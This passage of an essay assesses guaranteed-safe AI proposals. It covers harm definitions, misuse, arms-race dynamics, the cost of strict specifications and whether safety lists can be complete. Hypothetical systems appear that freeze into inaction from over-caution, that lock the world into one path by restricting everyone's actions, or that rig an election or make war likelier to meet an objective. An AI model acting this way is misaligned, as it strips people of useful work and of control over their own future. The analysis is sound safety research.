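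Non-domination also conflicts with other safety proposals. On this view, handing control to a benevolent AI is wrong if people can't take it back, however well the AI governs. Dalrymple's night watchman would also be unacceptable, because it could misuse its supreme power even if it never did. A watchman that citizens could dismiss would come closer to meeting the standard, but they would need a way to enforce the dismissal against a system with a monopoly on force.

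## Catastrophe when the system obeys its owner

A rule against domination limits what AI systems could do to people. But in two of the catastrophes from *AI Neorealism*, misuse and the security dilemma, people harm one another, and the AI may do exactly what its owner wants.

### Who crosses the boundary

Suppose a locksmiths' trade association runs an AI assistant that answers questions about locks. A man asks how to open a common model without a key, gets a correct answer and uses it to burgle a house. He crosses the householder's boundary, but the assistant only sends him a message he asked for. The answer costs almost nothing to provide and takes a few seconds. A penalty on side effects covers the burglary only if the engineers count it as an effect of the answer. A strict reversibility requirement would forbid the answer because nobody can make him forget it, but for the same reason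 it would forbid telling anyone anything.

Boundary preservation works better against misuse when the agent acts on the user's behalf, because a robot that opened a lock for a burglar would itself be crossing the boundary. But the burglar can get around this by asking for a plan and carrying out the last step himself.

Engineers could hold a system responsible only for harm it does directly, and not for harm that depends on a person's free choice. Dalrymple's original thesis for ARIA comes close to this approach, with specifications that focus on harm from within the system itself. Such specifications are easier to write but leave out most misuse. Dalrymple also warns in the thesis that its proposed machine-learning work, which ARIA later dropped, would make misuse much easier if it succeeded. A method for making AI obey any specification also works for a harmful one, and an owner who writes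 the specification can delete the generic properties. Dalrymple planned to guard against misuse through strict secrecy and a board that would decide what to release.

### Counterfactual harm

The most promising generic property for misuse is the thesis's template for limiting counterfactual harm, which uses inaction as its baseline. It is roughly:

P(someone suffers harm they would have escaped had the AI done nothing) ≤ p

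The thesis cites a line of work that began with a yes-or-no definition. According to Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, an action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is worse for the person than a default level of well-being.
- Taking this action instead of some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one.

The default depends on what the person can reasonably expect. For example, a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters earn much of their income from tips, but not in a country where tipping is not customary. The definition is generic, but someone must choose the default for each setting, and Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people will disagree about it.

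Beckers and colleagues also use a broader idea of causation than asking what would have happened without the action. In one of their examples, a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp shortly before rebels would have killed everyone there. The refugees would have died even if the drone had done nothing, so judged against inaction, it did them no harm. But Beckers and colleagues allow some actual facts to be held fixed, including the fact that the rebels did not kill these people. Then the refugees would have lived if the drone had not bombed them, so the drone harmed them.

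A companion work, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), measures the amount of harm. If u is the person's well-being in the actual outcome, u′ their well-being in the better alternative and d the default, then:

Harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

If several alternatives qualify, the harm is the largest value any of them gives. A householder whose well-being falls from a default of 1 to 0.6 after a burglary suffers a harm of 0.4, provided the alternative would have left them at 1.

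To see how the choice of definition affects a guarantee, suppose 10,000 people ask the assistant about the lock, and each would burgle at most one house:

| What the person would do | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Burgle nobody, with or without the answer | 9,980 |
| Burgle a house with or without the answer | 12 |
| Burgle a house only with the answer | 8 |

Compared with inaction, the assistant causes harm in 8 of 10,000 cases, or 0.08%. Under the definition from Beckers and colleagues, it also causes harm in the other 12 cases if those burglars used its answer, which brings the total to 0.20%. If the limit p is 0.1%, the assistant passes the first test and fails the second.

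Ignoring the 12 makes sense if every library has a book on locks, because refusing to answer would protect nobody. But suppose the man can learn the method only from three assistants, each made by a different company, and would try another if one refused. No single refusal would have prevented the burglary, so all three assistants pass the comparison with inaction, even though he needed one of them to do it. Under the broader definition, the assistant he used harmed the householder.

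*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares an action with a default action, which need not be inaction. For a doctor, the default might be to follow clinical guidelines. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who followed the guidelines would then never count as harming a patient, even if the medicine they prescribed caused a terrible allergic reaction. An AI developer could exploit the same weakness by choosing "answer as a search engine would" as the default. No answer that a search engine also gives would then count as harmful.

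Inaction is a questionable default too. *Quantifying Harm* discusses a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive. Compared with no treatment, the first harms nobody and the second harms 10%, who would have recovered without it. Beckers and colleagues compare all the options and get harm rates of 16% and 20%, because most patients who die under the first treatment would have survived under the second. They point out that a doctor who treated nobody would harm nobody if inaction were the default. An assistant that learned of a planned burglary and told no one would also harm nobody by this standard.

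The probability is also hard to establish, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the answer. Suppose researchers give the answer to 10,000 randomly chosen people and withhold it from another 10,000, and find 20 burglars in the first group and 12 in the second. At least 8 of the 20 must have needed the answer, but all 20 may have needed it if it also deterred 12 other would-be burglars by showing them how hard the lock is to open. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, explain that even complete data of this kind generally give only a range for the probability.

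Here the range is 0.08% to 0.20%. The lower figure is correct if the answer never puts anyone off. If people's choices are partly random and no hidden factor influences them, Watson and Beckers's formula gives 0.20% × 99.88%, or almost 0.20%. Whether the assistant meets a 0.1% limit therefore depends on an assumption the trial cannot confirm. A cautious verifier would use the upper figure and reject the assistant.

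Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Halpern, call the yes-or-no definition of harm an appealing starting point but admit that it would be hard to apply in a complex world model. Deciding whether an action caused harm is computationally intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small enough that this won't matter, but a model of everyone who might misuse an AI system would be large.

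### Allowing any behaviour or predicting it

The verifier also needs a model of what people will do with the system's output. If the model allows every possible behaviour, as in Dalrymple's response to the problem of persuasion, then for almost any useful answer it includes someone who uses the answer to hurt another person and would not have done so without it. The probability of counterfactual harm is then 1, so the verifier has to reject the answer. It would have to reject lock-picking instructions, but also train timetables and weather forecasts, since a burglar could use them to plan an escape or choose a dark night. Restricting the system to a script helps against persuasion but not here, because a burglar can also use an approved timetable.

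The alternative is to predict how people will behave, but then the guarantee is only as good as the prediction. Insurers can predict burglary rates because there are many burglars, and one person's surprising choice hardly changes the total. Individual choices don't average out for catastrophic misuse, because a single person may be enough to cause the catastrophe.

Suppose an AI service has a billion conversations a week. To keep the yearly risk of a catastrophe below 1 in 1,000, the chance of any one conversation causing one would have to be below about 1 in 52 trillion, which is too small for any study of human behaviour to establish.

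People also change their behaviour in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them, which would make the cars' earlier safety record unreliable. People who want to misuse an AI have a stronger reason to adapt. They can keep rewording a request until one version works, then share that version.

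A less extreme model would allow any motive but limit people's means. For example, engineers could assume that anyone might want to burgle a house, but that opening this lock takes a tool that shops sell only to licensed locksmiths. The verifier could then approve the answer without predicting who is honest. The guarantee would depend on the shops checking licences, which is easier to inspect than people's intentions. This works best when everyone who wants to do a particular kind of harm must pass the same checkpoint.

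### Screening DNA orders

DNA synthesis provides such a checkpoint. A supplier can screen every order, whoever placed it, so the safety property doesn't require a prediction about the customer. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a system that accepts useful sequences and verifies that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit.

Dickson doubts that anyone can prove such screening safe. He argues that if safety can't be proved against a threat this straightforward, people should be even more sceptical about guarantees against losing control of AI. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a cautious check that would not require predicting exactly what a sequence would do, but would block some useful therapies.

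That drawback is easier to accept for one kind of product than for everything an AI system might produce. A researcher with a blocked order could ask a safety board to review it, whereas an assistant that was equally cautious about every possible misuse would answer almost nothing. This favours deployment-specific properties, but a determined customer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. The property therefore protects the public only if every supplier adopts it, which probably takes a law. Other kinds of misuse need their own checkpoints, and some may have none. A group planning a coup, for instance, might need only good advice and willing supporters.

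### Two states that fear each other

In the security dilemma, each owner is a state. Suppose two rival states use AI to manage their missiles. Each system keeps the missiles inside its own country, stays within its budget, can stand them down within an hour and fires only on orders from its commanders. The commanders also ask it to reduce the time needed to launch. Doing so violates none of the generic properties, but each state sees the other preparing to launch faster and becomes more afraid.

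Fear can lead to war, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state loses 100 if it is struck first and 20 if it strikes first, whatever its rival had planned. It loses nothing if both wait. If the rival strikes with probability q, a state that waits loses 100q on average, so a state that wants to minimise its losses will strike once q is above 20%. The rival makes the same calculation, so when one side becomes more afraid, the other has more reason to strike.

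If a state were willing to accept boundary preservation, the rule would forbid its system from launching a first strike itself. But the system could still plan the attack and leave the launch to officers, as the assistant left the burglary to the man.

Comparing the strike with inaction could even make matters worse. If a system's model predicts that war will come anyway and kill the same people, then by this comparison a first strike harms almost nobody. Both states' systems could approve strikes because of that prediction, and the strikes would make it come true. The definition from Beckers and colleagues avoids this mistake, as it does in the drone case, because the strike is what actually kills people.

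A state could reassure a rival by using a missile controller proven never to fire first, but only if the state gave up the power to replace or overrule the controller.

### Limits, agreements and defences

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI mainly propose institutional answers to misuse and the security dilemma, such as limits on computing power. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a data centre whose specification includes legal caps on computing and a block on unauthorised programs. A verifier could check that the centre meets these requirements, but somebody has to set the cap, find unregistered centres and act against violators. A cap on large data centres would also not stop small models running on phones, which Omohundro warned in a comment on Ammann's defence might become capable of causing harm.

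States could also make agreements and use proofs to check each other's compliance. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that several nuclear treaties were possible largely because each side could verify that the others were not diverting nuclear activities to military purposes. An AI agreement might require proof that a cluster of computers had not exceeded a training limit. Ammann adds that cryptography can make such a proof convincing without revealing the secret information it relies on. Tests by outside experts usually require developers to share more sensitive information.

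Dickson asks how anyone would know that a machine is the one the proof describes and has no back door. Ammann proposes combining cryptographic identification with tamper-resistant hardware. That could link a proof to a machine, but it would not reveal a second machine in a secret bunker, so the agreement would still need inspectors.

Proofs also help only if states want the agreement. In an appendix to the ARIA thesis, Dalrymple modelled two players who each choose between racing ahead with ordinary AI and using only AI with safety guarantees. The result depends on how long the safe path takes and how much of unrestricted AI's profit it yields in the meantime. He estimated that people expected the safe path to take 30 years and yield 3% of the profit until then, which makes cooperation unattractive. He hoped a successful programme would shift these expectations to 13 years and 6%. At his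 discount rate of 5.33% a year, the safe path would then keep about 54% of the value of unrestricted AI, up from 23%.

In the model, this change produces a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. Each player then needs only proof that the other is complying. With expectations in between, the game can be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating even if the other complies, so the agreement would also need penalties. In a 2026 thesis, Ammann is less hopeful that countries will agree in time.

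Defending infrastructure requires less cooperation, since a country can protect its own water and power systems whatever its rivals do. Ammann argues that verified software gives defenders a lasting advantage, whereas an AI tool that finds bugs is just as useful to attackers. In the discussion of her argument, one commenter welcomed better software security but did not consider it an AI safety agenda. Another replied that the leading AI companies were far from able to protect their models from theft by a determined state. A stolen model may obey the thief, so even an obedient system can be misused if it is stolen.

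Better defences reduce the damage from misuse, but they don't always make war less likely. In the missile example, suppose stronger infrastructure halves the cost of being struck first, from 100 to 50. If nothing else changes, a state will strike only when q is above 40%, so peace is more stable. But the same defences protect a state from retaliation after its own attack. If they also halve the cost of striking first, from 20 to 10, the threshold returns to 20%.

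## What sufficiently strict properties would cost in usefulness

Engineers can close almost any gap in a list of safety properties by making its limits stricter, but this can also make the system less useful. For example, refusing every question about locks keeps an assistant from helping burglars, but also from helping people locked out of their own houses.

Joe Collman raised this problem in the same 2024 exchange in which he questioned Dalrymple about persuasion. He expected that a system cautious enough to satisfy a range of candidate safety specifications would end up paralyzed, either doing nothing or keeping the world locked into some least harmful path. That path might be unpleasant, because the specifications describe what is safe rather than what people want.

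The first kind of paralysis can arise even when each specification forbids few plans. Suppose each of 100 candidate specifications independently forbids 5% of useful plans. If a plan must satisfy all of them, only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of useful plans remain. Real specifications would overlap, which would leave more plans, but adding a specification can never permit a plan that another one forbids.

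Dalrymple agreed that if his approach failed, the most likely result would be a system that does nothing. He called the approach "de-pessimizing", apparently meaning that it aims to avoid the worst outcomes and that its failures should be mild. But he thought engineers could probably specify some valuable and ambitious tasks without paralyzing the system. His example was the fleet of scripted solar-panel robots, which must not harm animals or irreversibly alter buildings.

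### Tightening the limits on a solar-panel job

Suppose the robots have 90 days to supply as many of a town's 500 homes as they can. Engineers score each plan from 0 to 10 on three generic properties, counting only effects within the 90 days. In every plan except the first, the robots work only where the owner has agreed. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Homes | Irreversible changes | Boundary crossings | Resource use |
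|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt panels to every roof without asking | 500 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Fell the trees that shade roofs, then bolt panels on | 480 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Bolt panels to roofs | 450 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Clamp panels to roofs | 420 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Clamp panels on, with one remote switch for all of them | 410 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Clamp on cheap panels | 400 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Stand small panels in gardens | 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
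| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system chooses the plan that supplies the most homes while keeping all three scores within a common limit. The engineers then tighten the limit in steps:

| Limit | Chosen plan | Homes | Harm that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Bolt on without asking | 500 | Trespass and drilled roofs |
| 8 | Fell trees and bolt on | 480 | Lost trees and drilled roofs |
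| 6 | Bolt on | 450 | Drilled roofs |
| 4 | Clamp on | 420 | Faint marks on tiles |
| 3 | Clamp on with one switch | 410 | Anyone who steals one password can turn off every panel |
| 2 | Clamp on cheap panels | 400 | Faulty connectors start house fires three years later |
| 1 | Garden panels | 60 | The frames cover the burrows of a rare bee that the modellers left out |
| 0 | Do nothing | 0 | None from the robots |

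Each step down to a limit of 4 makes the job safer and reduces the number of homes only slightly. Below 4, the limit excludes the careful plan before the two that cut corners, because cutting corners saves resources. Tightening the limit from 4 to 2 reduces the number of homes by only 20 but replaces faint marks with house fires. Tightening it enough to prevent the fires reduces the number by another 340.

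A deployment-specific rule would reduce usefulness much less. If every connector had to pass a fire test, the engineers could keep the limit at 4 and know that the system would never choose the dangerous panels, even if it later had to save money. But to write that rule, someone would have to foresee that the connectors could be a fire risk.

The deontic sufficiency hypothesis requires a feasible policy that brings every feature to exactly zero. No robot that clamps anything to a roof can do that if a mark on a tile counts as an irreversible change. Engineers would have to define the feature so that faint marks score zero, and a careless definition could also give more serious damage a score of zero.

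Paralysis may not be dangerous in itself. In an online discussion of a related proposal, which would let an AI act only if no plausible hypothesis predicted major harm, one participant argued that early advanced AI doesn't need to take charge of a burning aeroplane. It could still do important work, such as inventing technology, where hesitation does less harm. The participant worried that programmers whose AI did nothing would keep lowering its level of caution until it did something useful. In the solar example, a company disappointed with 60 homes at a limit of 1 would be tempted to raise it to 2, which would lead to the fires. Freezing is also more dangerous once AI is running a power grid or an air traffic system.

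### Locking the world into a safe path

Whether a cautious system does nothing or tries to control people depends partly on whose actions the specification covers. A system can satisfy "the robots injure nobody" by doing nothing. Doing nothing may not satisfy "at most one catastrophe per millennium", because people could still cause a catastrophe. If the rule covers the whole world, the most reliable way to satisfy it may be to restrict everyone to actions whose risks the system can calculate.

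Dalrymple thought lock-in could happen if the specification framework didn't handle causation or decisions the way he hoped. He argued that locking in one path makes the future far more predictable than it needs to be to meet a threshold such as one catastrophe per millennium. His remedies were time limits and the penalty on settling more facts about the future than a task requires.

He took the objective behind this penalty from theoretical work on how agents choose actions. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) introduced it as the "free energy of the expected future", which measures the difference between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires. The desired future is fixed, so the agent can reduce the difference only by acting to change what it predicts, as *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) explains.

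In Dalrymple's version, the desired future comes from a filter. The system takes the possible futures in its world model, keeps those in which its goal is met, and tries to make its own outcomes resemble that mixture. He gave only a one-sentence description, but one way to write it is to choose the plan π that minimises:

D(P_π ‖ P₀(· | G))

P_π is the probability distribution of outcomes if the system carries out the plan, and P₀ is the distribution if it doesn't intervene. "| G" restricts P₀ to futures in which the goal is met. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far the first distribution is from the second.

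Suppose the town is also electing a mayor, and each of four candidates wins in 25% of the futures in which the panels go up. A plan that installs the panels and leaves the relative probabilities of those futures unchanged has a divergence of 0 bits. If the plan also guarantees that one candidate wins, the divergence is log₂(1/0.25), or 2 bits. A system that settled 1,000 independent questions, each as uncertain as a coin toss, would have a divergence of 1,000 bits.

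The filter improves on a plain penalty for departing from the status quo. If the panels had only a 1% chance of going up without the robots, even the least disruptive plan that was certain to succeed would diverge from the unfiltered status quo by at least 6.6 bits. The filter removes that part of the penalty, so the system can do its job without being penalized for the change people asked for. This partly answers Wei Dai's question of how an AI could avoid interfering and still accomplish its goals.

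Collman objects that people want many facts to stay fixed even when a specification leaves them out, and this objection still applies. Suppose the robots notice a leaking gas main with a 50% chance of exploding, and the specification doesn't cover explosions the robots didn't cause. Reporting the leak would prevent the explosion and add 1 bit to the divergence. Rigging an election between two equally popular candidates would also add 1 bit. To penalise only the rigging, engineers would have to list the good outcomes that a system is allowed to make more certain.

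The filter can also introduce harms when the goal is unlikely. Suppose that without the robots, the town could get its panels in 90 days only through a voluntary scheme, with a probability of 1 in a million, or through emergency orders during a war, with a probability of 3 in a million. War then occurs in 75% of the filtered futures. A plan that installs the panels in peacetime has a divergence of at least 2 bits, and the system could reduce this by making war more likely. Other properties might forbid that, but they would conflict with the objective. The problem is worst for ambitious tasks, because without AI they would rarely succeed outside unusual circumstances.

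### Surgery, vaccination and stopping an aggressor

Strict boundary preservation also forbids some acts that most people consider right, as in Leventov's cases of the surgeon and Hitler. Lakin suggested two fixes, allowing for consent and minimising violations overall, though he noted that consent doesn't always cancel a violation.

The table applies three rules to five cases. It counts a forced injection, an infection and a killing as one violation each.

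| Case | No crossings | Crossings only with consent | Fewest crossings without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon operates on a patient who has agreed. | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| A surgeon operates on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die of a burst appendix. | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| A clinic vaccinates 500 people against their will, which prevents 600 infections. | Forbids | Forbids | Requires |
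| A guard kills an attacker who is about to kill two people. | Forbids | Forbids | Requires |
| A guard kills a bystander because a kidnapper will otherwise kill two hostages. | Forbids | Forbids | Requires |

Consent works well for planned surgery and voluntary vaccination, but an unconscious patient can't give it. Minimising violations doesn't help that patient either, because a burst appendix kills from inside the boundary and so doesn't count as a violation. Doctors usually act on what such a patient would probably want. An AI system could do the same, but it would need a model of people's preferences, and boundaries were attractive largely because they seemed not to require one.

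Consent also becomes harder to get when an action affects many people. If the solar robots need permission from all 40 owners in a block of flats, and each owner independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, the robots will get permission only 13% of the time. A majority vote would let more projects go ahead, but would allow the robots to act against the wishes of up to 19 owners.

An aggressor won't consent to being stopped. Minimising violations permits the guard to stop the attacker, but it also requires him to kill the bystander. Nozick called a similar view a "utilitarianism of rights" and proposed treating rights as limits on what anyone may do, not as quantities to maximise.

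Dalrymple's night-watchman formula avoids adding up victims by looking only at the worst-treated citizen. But it gives the watchman no reason to kill an attacker who would otherwise kill two people, because the worst-treated citizen is dead either way. It would favour tackling the attacker if that were enough to stop the killings, since the worst-treated citizen would then be bruised rather than dead.

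A better fix comes from the law of self-defence. Roughly, attackers lose protection to the extent necessary to stop their attack, while bystanders keep theirs. This gives the usual answer in both guard cases without counting deaths. But the specification then has to define an attacker, and two states that fear each other's missiles may each sincerely believe the other is the aggressor.

Engineers could avoid the question by forbidding the system to use force and leaving defence to people. This wouldn't limit the solar robots, but it would rule out much of a night watchman's job. Strict boundaries therefore leave a system useful for ordinary jobs but much less useful for protecting the world from other people's AI.

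### How much of AI's value would survive

In the original ARIA thesis, Dalrymple argued that countries or companies could agree to a period of using advanced AI only with safety guarantees, if it lasted less than 15 years and they still gained more than 5% of the value that unconstrained AI could provide. A commenter on *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, an online post about the thesis, called this a "95% safety tax". The commenter doubted that people would adopt such a system voluntarily, and expected that preventing bad actors from relaxing the constraints would require worldwide enforcement.

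In the thesis's model, the restrictions reduce usefulness only while they last. After discounting, a 13-year wait that yields 5% of the unrestricted value in the meantime preserves about 53% of the total value, and one that yields nothing preserves 51%. Shortening the wait to 10 years, with the same 5% yield, would preserve 62%. The length of the wait therefore matters much more than the yield during it. Dalrymple's forecast for a successful programme was a 10-year wait with a yield of about 17%, which would preserve 66%.

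This is little comfort to a company that could go bankrupt during the wait. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* supports the commenter's worry, because in its model companies can profit from deploying unverified AI systems while others bear much of the risk. It also describes how the "verifiable share" of AI's work limits the real value the economy gets from AI. It predicts that the cost of automating work will fall faster than the cost of having people check it.

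Even reaching the 5% target requires engineers to specify enough valuable work, and nobody seems to have measured how much they can specify. The closest evidence addresses a different question. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used AI models to rate 17,951 tasks from American occupations by how easily developers could train an AI to do them by trial and error. Two of its criteria resemble what guaranteed-safe AI needs, namely whether someone can check the outcome and whether a computer can simulate the setting cheaply and faithfully.

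The results suggest that the share is limited but not tiny. About 44% of the tasks require a body, so they scored zero. The rest averaged 5.2 out of 10 for checking outcomes and 5.6 for simulation. At least a quarter of these (14% of all the tasks) scored 7 or more for checking, but at least another quarter scored 3 or less.

Power plant operators, electricity dispatchers and air traffic controllers scored higher on this index than earlier measures of exposure to AI would suggest, because their work has checkable outcomes and instruments that give quick feedback. That fits ARIA's early interest in grids and transport. But occupations that scored high on this index and low on an earlier one accounted for only 3.3% of jobs in a sample of 93.7 million. Chief executives were among those who scored low on this index and high on the earlier one, partly because people disagree about what counts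 as success in their work.

The index is only a rough guide to what engineers could specify safely. Stonemasons score zero on it, and solar-panel installation presumably would too, although Dalrymple thinks engineers can specify that task. Mental health counsellors score slightly above the median, although Ammann considers a formal safety specification for open conversation intractable. An outcome can be easy to check even if the possible harms are hard to list. For example, anyone can see whether a solar panel produces electricity, but they can't tell from that how its connectors will perform in three years.

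Strict limits also reduce the value of the work that engineers can specify. Suppose, for illustration, that this work makes up 14% of AI's potential value. At a limit of 4, the solar robots supply 420 of the 500 homes, or 84%. If other jobs kept the same proportion, about 12% of AI's value would remain, well above Dalrymple's target. At a limit of 1, the robots supply 60 homes, and the share falls to 1.7%.

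## How anyone could show that a list is complete

People might accept less useful AI in return for safety, but only if the list of properties ruled out catastrophe. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, doubts that anyone can prove this for a system in an open world. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his reason: such a proof "relies on perfect epistemic uncertainty quantification, which is impossible". Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that comes from ignorance rather than chance. For example, someone who rolls a die they believe is fair can give the odds of each number. To measure their epistemic uncertainty perfectly, they would also have to know the odds that the die is loaded in some way they have never thought of.

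Dietterich was responding to the proposal *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, which sets out conditions under which self-driving cars provably cause no accidents. At first, the conditions were that other cars obey the rules and the sensors work. Later edits added that no pedestrian jumps out where the car can't avoid them, and that no meteor or lightning strikes the car. The additions are sensible, but nothing in the proof had shown that they were missing. Dietterich suggested calling the field provable safety "modulo assumptions" and judging its progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions.

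A sound overapproximation answers part of his objection. The modellers of the chocolate warehouse don't need to know the odds of a heatwave if their temperature range includes heatwave temperatures. But widening the range doesn't protect the worker locked inside, because the specification left out the worker's safety.

### Meeting a list and having the right list

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification, which is checking that a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs.

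A program can pass verification even when its specification is worthless. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a small program that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The proof checker accepted an AI-written specification that allowed any result for some inputs, and also one that required nothing. A completeness measure based on altered versions of the program gave the AI's specification 0.36 and an exact one 0.94. The specification that required nothing still scored 0.09, because the checker couldn't prove an unrelated detail in one altered version.

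Engineers could test a safety list in a similar way. They would take a safe plan for a town's water supply, alter it to include various disasters, and count how many altered plans the list rejects. This would quickly expose a weak list, but a perfect score would show only that the list rejects the disasters someone thought of.

### Categories that cover every case

One way to avoid omissions is to start with categories that together cover everything. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify societal-scale harms from AI by asking up to five questions about the technology's creators:

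| Question | Type of harm if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is a unified group primarily accountable for creating it? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did they expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference |
| Are they mainly acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponisation |

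If every answer is yes, the harm is type 6, state weaponisation. Every harm fits one of the types because each question has only two answers. Safety engineers use the same logic in fault trees, which start from a failure and branch on conditions until they have covered every case.

Critch and Russell point out that an exhaustive classification can still be useless. For example, sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover all of them. They sorted harms by accountability because it helps people see where new risks might arise and which policies might work.

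Accountability is less useful to a verifier. Suppose a factory's AI poisons a river. The harm is type 4 if the owners expected the risk and type 3 if they didn't, but the same rule would have protected the river in both cases. The tree also sorts harms without defining harm. To turn it into a specification, somebody would have to find a property Pᵢ for each type i and show that:

If Pᵢ holds, no societal-scale harm of type i occurs.

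Together, these six claims amount to the original coverage claim, and the tree proves none of them. The tree is more useful as a checklist for trying the generic properties against each type. They turn out to be weakest on type 1, which includes the economic squeeze, and on types 5 and 6, which include misuse.

Critch and Russell describe type 1 as a hedge in case the other types aren't exhaustive. Adding an "everything else" category completes any list, but nobody can write a checkable property that forbids everything in that category. For type 1, they propose that governments regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs, and that an oversight body watch how algorithms interact worldwide.

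Critch and Russell's analysis suggests one more generic property. They want systems to act more cautiously when more copies are running, which they call scope sensitivity. A chatbot that persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park gives them a relaxing walk, but a million copies giving the same advice would fill the park. Scope sensitivity would help with harms that build up from many small actions, such as purchases of farmland, as long as the buyers were copies of one system and had a roughly accurate count of the copies.

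Published lists are much less complete than the tree. The March 2026 version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) groups 1,725 risks from 74 documents into 24 kinds. The average framework covered 8 of the 24, and the broadest covered 20. Only 7% included risks from several AI systems interacting. The 24 kinds may be incomplete too, because they come from the same literature and can't include a danger that nobody has written about.

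### Outcomes that developers must rule out

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers name specific outcomes to rule out, instead of making the vague claim that their AI won't cause a catastrophe. Examples are the AI developing weapons of mass destruction, or its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaving the company's server. Developers then check whether any part of the deployment could cause such an outcome, alone or together with other parts. Checking the parts together could reveal interactions like the one between the grid controller and the car-charging system, but only if both belong to the deployment under review.

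Specific outcomes are easier to check than "catastrophe", but the argument covers only the outcomes that developers name. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who found that safety arguments often omit important threats and that evaluators may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern after analysing the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Clymer and colleagues therefore want independent experts to write an opposing "risk case", which a regulator would weigh against the developer's argument, as in a trial. Those experts would have a strong reason to look for omissions, which a developer seeking approval may not have.

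Some of their arguments also use an easier standard than completeness. A red team, which plays the attacker, only has to be about as good at finding routes to disaster as the users and AI systems that might try, even if it misses some. This standard is reasonable for ordinary criminals but hard to meet against an AI that plans better than the red team. It also doesn't help with the economic squeeze, which can happen without anyone trying to cause it.

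Song and colleagues want a safety case to assess a system's whole life cycle, all its safety techniques, and how its components interact with the outside world. This broader scope covers more dangers, but somebody still has to identify them.

### What an official list adds

*The Singapore Consensus* contains a semi-official list of dangers. More than 100 people from 11 countries, including government officials and staff of leading AI companies, attended the conference that discussed it. The report calls for tests of AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people and do AI research, and of their chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge. It also warns that people can split some harmful tasks into parts that each look harmless. Most of these dangers involve persuasion or misuse, which generic properties do little to prevent.

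Generic properties can cover harms that a list of named dangers omits. The Singapore list doesn't mention aquifers, but a reversibility rule would forbid pumping so much water from one that the ground compacts, if the world model included the aquifer. The named dangers are topics for testing and research, so engineers would have to turn each one into a precise property before a verifier could use it.

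One entry, loss of control, comes close to the rule against domination. Song and colleagues define it as AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", and they include cases where people give up control passively. A property based on this definition could therefore cover the economic squeeze.

It makes sense to use both kinds of list, and the overlap between lists can help estimate how many dangers are missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking the fish they catch and counting how many turn up in the next catch. Suppose two teams each list 20 dangers, and 10 appear on both lists. Each team found half of the dangers on the other's list, so if they worked independently, each found about half of all the dangers. That makes about 40 in total, with 10 on neither list. But teams that have read the same literature will have more overlap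 than independent teams, which makes this estimate too low.

### AI that searches for gaps

Dalrymple, posting as davidad in 2022, proposed AI services called "elicitors" to help people write specifications. Some would generate trajectories that satisfied the current specification but that people would strongly reject, so that they could add the missing properties. Ammann proposes something similar, and Song and colleagues call for scalable ways to find loopholes in specifications as well as in finished systems.

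Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, tried a small version of this. They gave GPT-5 simple requirements, such as "Only students can be enrolled in courses", and asked for examples that met or broke each one. They then tested these examples on thousands of wrong specifications, mostly written by students. The tests missed 38% of the wrong specifications on average with one example of each kind per requirement, and 6% with five of each kind. But GPT-5 produced a full set of valid examples for only 35 of the 43 requirements, and the tests caught every wrong specification for just 5 of those.

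GPT-5 and the students made some of the same mistakes. One requirement was that a professor cannot teach colleagues, which in context meant professors who teach the same course. Many students took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, and GPT-5 did the same in all three runs. Someone who misunderstands a requirement in the same way as the author is unlikely to find a gap. Cunha and Macedo could identify the errors because they had a correct specification for each requirement, which nobody has for catastrophe.

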